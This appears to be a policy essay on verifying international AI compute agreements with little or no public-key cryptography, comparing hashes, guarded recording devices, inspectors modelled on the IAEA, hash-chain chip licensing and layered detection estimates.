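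The hashes commit the operator to a record without revealing it. This works if the operator can't find different data with the same hash, and if the verifier can't work out the data from the hash. Short messages are a risk because the verifier can guess them. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together creates far too many possibilities to try.

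Hashes also help the two sides choose random numbers for the cleaning step. If the operator chose the port numbers, it could use them to send messages. Instead, each side picks a number and gives the other a hash of it. They reveal the numbers only after exchanging hashes, so neither can change its choice in response to the other's. The device then combines the numbers by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 would give 1101. Real numbers would have to be much longer, since anyone could work out a four-digit number from its hash by hashing all 16 possibilities.

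None of these steps uses a private key, but sending the hashes to the verifier may involve signatures. In Cankaya's overview, the recording device signs the hashes, and one suggested reason is to stop the operator from dropping some on the way. Cankaya has not settled where the verifier's equipment would be. If it were in another country and relied on the signature, an operator with the device's private key could disconnect the device, run permitted work on other chips and send signed hashes of that work instead. Every later check would succeed. The hashes would not need a signature if the verifier's recorder were in a guarded room next to the device, connected to it by a fibre that inspectors could follow by eye.

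The programs that check the operator's data are another possible weak point. Cankaya suggests that a simple device could confirm both sides have signed a program before the computers in the guarded room run it. But an operator who had the verifier's private key could get approval for a program that overlooks violations. The two sides could avoid this by bringing the program in on a disc and comparing its hash with one on paper.

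The system still doesn't rely on keys alone, because a false record also has to pass the re-run. Cankaya treats seals, physically unclonable functions and signing keys as useful extra layers, but never as the only defence against tampering. The design also doesn't require trust in the fast chips that repeat large calculations. A small, simple computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, then compares the two answers itself. A corrupted chip can't fake a match, because it doesn't know which answer to produce.

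A later version might replace the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove that a calculation was correct without showing the data. This could bring back the dependence on public-key mathematics, since many of these proofs rely on elliptic curves. Others, such as zk-STARKs, rely on hashes instead but are longer. The proofs are also slow to generate. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights.

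The complete system has not been built. A software simulation of the recording device handled about 39 megabits a second, while a site with 100,000 chips might send 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design suits inference best. To monitor a training run, the verifier would have to either isolate all the chips in the run as one group or record the much heavier traffic between them.

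### Repairs and their costs

A verifier can remove most private keys from these mechanisms, but each replacement costs time, staff or equipment.

| Repair | Cryptography that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read devices in person | None | Staff time, and no news between visits |
| Sealed local storage | None | Checking the seals, and late evidence |
| Couriers | None, or a hash | Transport and guards |
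| Shared keys loaded by hand | Shared keys | A visit to every device, and protection of the keys |
| Hash-based signatures | Private keys | Longer signatures, and sometimes new hardware |
| Duplicate recorders | None | More equipment to buy and protect |

Reading devices in person is practical for a few main meters but slow for a whole site. If a site had 2,300 rack meters and each took five minutes to read, one inspector would need about 24 working days. A random sample of 300 would take about three days. Sealed memory cards would let the inspector collect the full power trace instead of a total, but the verifier would still learn of a violation only after the visit.

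Couriers could realistically carry even the hashes of a large site's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 100,000 chips could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year if the device hashed every packet separately. With one hash per 100 packets, this falls to 2 petabytes a year, or 5.5 terabytes a day. A courier would then have to collect one 28-terabyte hard drive about every five days. An inspector could also write down a single hash of each day's data, which would reveal whether anyone had altered the drive in transit.

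Shared keys allow remote monitoring to continue. Storing them is easy, since the keys for 2,300 meters would take up less than 100 kilobytes. The expense comes from visiting every meter and ensuring that the operator can't extract its key. A device can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing its key each day with the key's hash and deleting the old one. A thief with today's key could then forge future readings but not those from previous days.

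The verifier's list of keys would be an obvious target, since a thief who copied it could imitate every meter. The verifier could also use the list to fabricate evidence. Two inspectorates could reduce both risks by each loading its own key into every meter. Each reading would then carry two tags, and neither inspectorate could forge the other's.

Hash-based signatures would protect only against a mathematical break, not against theft of the private key. They are also long. The shortest signature in the SLH-DSA standard is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A meter that signed its readings every minute would produce about 4 gigabytes of signatures a year, three times as much data as the readings. Signing once an hour would reduce this to 69 megabytes.

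Signature length matters less for firmware updates, which are rare, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends quantum-resistant signatures for them. Eight companies, including the AI chip designers Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Nvidia, called for a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

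Duplicate recorders work for power readings as well as network traffic. Each side could clamp its own meter to the same cable and keep its own readings, so the operator couldn't rewrite the verifier's copy. For traffic, the operator has the larger burden because it has to keep the data behind the hashes. At 100,000 chips, that data could reach 1,260 petabytes a year without compression. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site.

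If two recorders produce different records, an outsider can't tell which is false. A third recorder, perhaps belonging to a neutral country, could provide a majority. All three would have to be close to the cable they measured, and therefore inside the operator's building. Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment securely and how to power it.

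## Whether physical access can replace cryptography

Most ways of removing a private key from a mechanism put an inspector, a courier or the verifier's own equipment inside the operator's building. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that a state can often make up for a missing mechanism by granting more access, though most of the mechanisms they review still need years of research. For example, no existing chip can reliably prove to a hostile government what code it ran, but the verifier wouldn't need such a chip if the operator let inspectors read the code.

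Scher and Thiergart have immature technology of every kind in mind. Applied to cryptography, their claim needs five premises:

- Someone on site can confirm whatever a signature would have confirmed.
- The state will let inspectors in, and keep letting them in.
- There are enough inspectors for the sites that matter.
- Inspections don't give away secrets.
- Physical evidence is harder to corrupt than a key.

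### Seeing instead of signing

A cryptographic signature on a meter reading shows which meter produced it and when. An inspector standing in front of the meter can see both directly. The inspector can also see a rack of chips, a missing cable or a circuit breaker that is switched off.

Inspectors cannot see a calculation, however. When they ask to read the code, the operator's software controls what appears on the screen. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may struggle to be sure they are reading the real code. Inspectors can get around this by starting a server from their own drive or by repeating the declared work on a computer they trust. Physical access can therefore replace a cryptographic signature if inspectors can see the fact in question or test it independently.

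A chip can also sign a report every minute for a year, and any country with the public key can check them all, whereas an inspector can vouch only for the hours of the visit, and only to people who trust the inspector. In a dispute between the United States and China, each side would probably believe its own witnesses. A neutral inspectorate would help, but Mauricio Baker and four co-authors warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that one could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

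### Getting in and staying in

States already admit inspectors on a large scale. In June 2025, 191 states had agreements in force that let the IAEA check their nuclear material (IAEA, 2025). The agency also has a right of "complementary access", which gets inspectors into a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. It used this right 183 times in 2018 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*).

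Iran shows how a state can withdraw access despite such an agreement. Inspections there broke down after military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's director general told Iran that it could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances (IAEA report, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but full inspections had not resumed, and the director general was still urging Iran to give access to its enriched uranium (IAEA statement, 2025).

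A gap like this would damage an AI agreement more than a nuclear one, because uranium leaves traces. When inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace, so an operator could expel the inspectors, finish a month-long run, copy the model to a drive and take it away. The same chips could still be there when the inspectors returned, so counting them would not reveal the run.

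The verifier could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, as Baker et al. suggest by analogy with nuclear practice. Signed reports have the same weakness as inspections, because an operator willing to expel inspectors can also unplug the network. But a chip that needs a new licence every month would still restrict the operator after the inspectors had left.

### The size of the inspectorate

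IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, carrying out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 places, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the agency still had the roughly 275 core inspectors it had in 2021, they averaged about 51 days each in the field that year. The IAEA reports similar numbers of activities and places for 2024.

The number of large data centres is similar to the number of places the IAEA covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though not all of them do AI work. Suppose inspectors visit each of 1,000 such sites every month, examine 300 random chips per visit, and take 15 minutes per chip. One visit takes 75 hours, or a little over nine working days shared among the team. A year of visits takes 112,500 working days, which requires about 2,200 inspectors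 at 51 days each.

Smaller sites are a bigger problem because there could be so many of them. If about a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted by Epoch AI were in groups of 100, inspectors would have 20,000 more sites to visit. The table is based on the assumptions that two inspectors spend one day a month at each small site and that it takes five people to keep one resident inspector on duty around the clock.

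| Arrangement | Inspectors | Compared with the IAEA's 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits to 1,000 large sites | 2,200 | 8 times |
| Resident inspectors at 1,000 large sites | 5,000 | 18 times |
| Monthly visits to 20,000 small sites | 9,400 | 34 times |
| Resident inspectors at 20,000 small sites | 100,000 | 364 times |

Cost is probably not the main obstacle at large sites. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and support, 5,000 inspectors cost $1.25 billion a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s that have inadequate security features would cost $120 billion, which would pay for those inspectors for 96 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from using inspectors, because operators replace their chips every few years anyway.

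Finding enough people who understand AI hardware could be harder, especially as the industry grows. The amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards rose by 24% between 2010 and 2018, as World Nuclear News reported, and the IAEA (2019) said the effort it needed was still increasing. AI computing capacity is growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months. But a larger site needs barely any more samples, so the number of inspectors depends mainly on the number of sites.

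Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer buildings to make inspection affordable. The owners could still own the chips and use them over the network, as cloud customers do now. But a country that moved its chips abroad would depend on the host country to keep them running.

### What inspectors remember

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people are badly suited to examining secrets. Both sides can check a computer program byte by byte to make sure it keeps and sends only what its task requires, but no one can check an inspector's memory that way.

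The risk that an inspector will leak secrets is greater for some secrets than for others. An inspector could not memorise the 671 billion weights of a large model, but might remember a new training method after reading a few lines of code, and a competitor might find the method more valuable than the weights. Reading the code is therefore one of the riskiest substitutes for a technical mechanism, although it is also the most direct.

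One way to reduce the risk of inspectors leaking secrets is to isolate them. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Another is to use AI auditors, which could investigate as flexibly as a person and have their memory wiped afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes this option as promising but says it is uncertain when such systems will be reliable enough.

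Inspectors can also guard a computer that examines the secrets for them. Cankaya's guarded room works this way, and only the verdict leaves it. If each of 3,000 checks produced a yes or no, the results would total 375 bytes.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

Whether the last premise holds depends partly on how many times the operator has to repeat an attack. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software and firmware. Well-funded groups could also disturb a chip's supply voltage or read its secrets from its emissions. States could open a chip in a laboratory and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

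Ansari concludes that defeating a mechanism should cost companies and other groups more than complying with it, and that an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari considers absolute security the wrong standard. CNAS takes a similar view of security features on chips, and suggests that tamper-evident chips could be enough where people can inspect them occasionally.

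This argument supports physical evidence, which has never been perfectly secure, but it also supports keys. Extracting a private key in a laboratory is slow, and the attacker has to repeat it for every chip. Calculating the keys might be slow too. A quantum computer that needed three days per key, as in Alice & Bob's estimate for RSA-2048, would take 164 years to calculate the keys of 20,000 chips. An attacker would do better to calculate the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, since that one key covers every chip.

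That attack also escapes Ansari's standard, because the operator never touches the hardware and inspectors find no marks. A physical attack can escape it too. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a hidden flaw added to every chip in a production run during design, manufacture or packaging. Inspectors who compared two of these chips would see no difference. Someone could also plant such a flaw in a power meter or a camera, so avoiding keys doesn't remove the risk.

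### People as evidence

A large scheme needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. In an interview in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, someone experienced in chip manufacturing said many people at the company would normally know about a change to a chip's design. Training a model also takes a large staff. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models.

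If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A state would choose its 20 carefully and watch them, so the real figure could be much lower. Baker et al. also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI.

Whistleblowers can report violations without cryptography. People who report over the internet normally rely on encryption to stay anonymous, but Baker et al. also propose regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff. A whistleblower doesn't stand out if inspectors meet everyone.

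### Goals that inspectors cannot easily meet

Four of the governance goals depend on ties between things that an inspector may be unable to observe, or can observe only briefly.

Timing a reply to check a chip's location remotely locates only the chip's key. Nothing ties the key to the chip, so the chip may be in another country. An inspector next to the chip can link the two, but only during the visit. Between visits, a sealed box with a shared key loaded by hand could keep answering, and the seal would tie the box to the chip.

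Cryptography saves the most money when the goal is to locate chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for locating chips would cost less than $1 million over several years. At $250,000 each, $1 million would pay four inspectors for one year. Inspectors could realistically check only a sample of the chips exported to dozens of countries.

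Remote licensing and disabling only work if the chip can distinguish the regulator's order from a forgery. An inspector on site can disconnect the power or remove a part without sending the chip an order, but this is no longer remote control. In one licensing design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. Achieving this without people on site requires some form of cryptography.

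A regulator could license chips without public-key cryptography by sharing a separate secret key with each chip and using it to compute a tag for each month's licence. However, every chip's key would be in the operator's building, and an operator that extracted one could license that chip forever.

A chain of hashes would avoid storing a secret in the chip. The regulator picks a secret number, hashes it 120 times and has the manufacturer store the final result in the chip. In the first month the regulator releases the 119th result as a licence, which the chip hashes once and compares with the stored value. The next month it releases the 118th, and so on for ten years. This scheme would still work if RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were broken. But it would fail the strict test for public-key-free evidence, because the regulator's secret number works like a private key, and an operator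 that stole it could issue all 120 licences at once.

The main objection to remote disabling is political, because a state can't override a disabled chip as easily as it can expel an inspector. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the few producing states this power. The designers of the guarantee processor have proposed requiring approval from several governments. According to Ansari, they also consider fully automatic compliance checks on the device unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would think the checks violate their sovereignty.

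Without a trustworthy signature, the hash of the tested model doesn't show that the computer answering customers is running that model. An inspector could bring the tested model to the data centre on a drive, load it and compare its hash with one on paper, but the operator could load a different model after the inspector left.

Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the tests through the service that customers use and comparing the results. But the operator might recognise the test questions and send them to the approved model, while customers get a different one. Re-running a random sample of real answers is a better check, because the operator doesn't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose. Cankaya's design does this with hashes and a guarded recording device. Physical access can therefore link the approved model to the one customers use, but only if the verifier also keeps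 a continuous record between visits.

According to Scher and Thiergart, honest developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so a mismatch between the two versions doesn't prove cheating. An inspector at one data centre also can't rule out a second copy of the model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored buildings, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them.

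**Checks on secret data.** Sometimes the verifier and the operator both have information to keep secret from each other. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator that saw the questions could prepare the model to pass. The verifier has to know that the agreed test ran on the real model, without either side seeing the other's secrets.

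Confidential computing runs code in a trusted execution environment, which signs the result. In a demonstration that Harack describes, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code on data they kept from one another, and all three could inspect the code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works on a limited scale for less sensitive data. Harack thinks it is good enough to start checking commercial models, but warns against relying on it to hold up if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

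For state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Like Cankaya's guarded room, it would check the operator's data against earlier hashes. Guards and a limited connection to the outside would do much of what confidential computing does with a protected chip and its private key. Privacy-preserving computation is usually an alternative to inspectors, but this version needs guards on site.

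### The case for building checks into chips

CNAS argues for the opposite approach to Scher and Thiergart's. It describes the IAEA as slow and complex, and wants chips to provide trustworthy evidence themselves so that governments can write more flexible rules. Many chips already have some of the necessary features. Similar technology stops people from installing unauthorised apps on iPhones and helps prevent cheating in online games. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could harden these features for AI chips in 18 months to four years.

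More than two years later, Ansari still listed on-chip meters among the mechanisms that need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites an estimate that new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. The designers of the guarantee processor are confident that some version will work, but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related security technologies in 2024 alone. The paper predicts that, without a major effort, security features on AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. A separate monitoring device is easier to secure, because its designers don't have to make it fast and an inspector can replace it without replacing the AI chip.

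The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access at first, to make up for missing technology, and later use tamper-resistant chips so that fewer inspections are needed. If public-key cryptography failed after the inspectorate had shrunk, the verifier would need those inspectors back at short notice.

### Combining layers

Baker et al. would avoid this risk by using several methods at once. They describe six layers: security features on chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations without the others. Baker et al. think operators could probably get around the three technical layers today, and that these layers need substantial research before states can rely on them.

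As with seals, adding a layer helps less if it shares a weakness with the others. Suppose a site has two layers, a counter on each chip that records its operations and a meter that records each pod's power. When both work, the counts expose a certain violation 80% of the time and the power readings 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so the verifier detects it 94% of the time.

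Now suppose both layers send their results with the same type of signature, and there is a 20% chance that the operator can forge it. If the operator can, both layers fail. The chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.94, or about 75%, which is less than the counts alone would achieve with an unforgeable signature. Adding more layers with the same signature could not raise this above 80%.

The verifier could instead have an inspector collect the power readings by hand, but the operator might bribe the inspector. Suppose the chance of that is also 20% and is independent of the first risk.

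| Situation | Probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and inspector both sound | 64% | 94% |
| Only the signature sound | 16% | 80% |
| Only the inspector sound | 16% | 70% |
| Neither sound | 4% | 0% |

Weighted by probability, the chances of detection add up to about 84%. Two physical layers that relied on the same inspector would reach only 75%, the same as two layers that shared a signature, if their detection rates were the same. On these numbers, a verifier that already has inspectors on site gains by also keeping a signed layer, even if it doubts the signature.

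Extra layers of verification at one site can't make up for a gap elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four claims: the operator did the work it declared, that work follows the rules, known data centres did no undeclared work, and no hidden data centres exist. An operator that wants to cheat will cheat on the claim the verifier checks least well. If the chance of detection is 84% at a declared site and 40% at a hidden one, the operator will build the hidden one, and a third layer at the declared site wouldn't change that choice.

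Neither layer in the example applies to a hidden site, because the verifier has no meter there and receives no signed counts from it. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can cover all four claims, and Baker et al. rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple to set up. They are less reliable at a small site with few staff.
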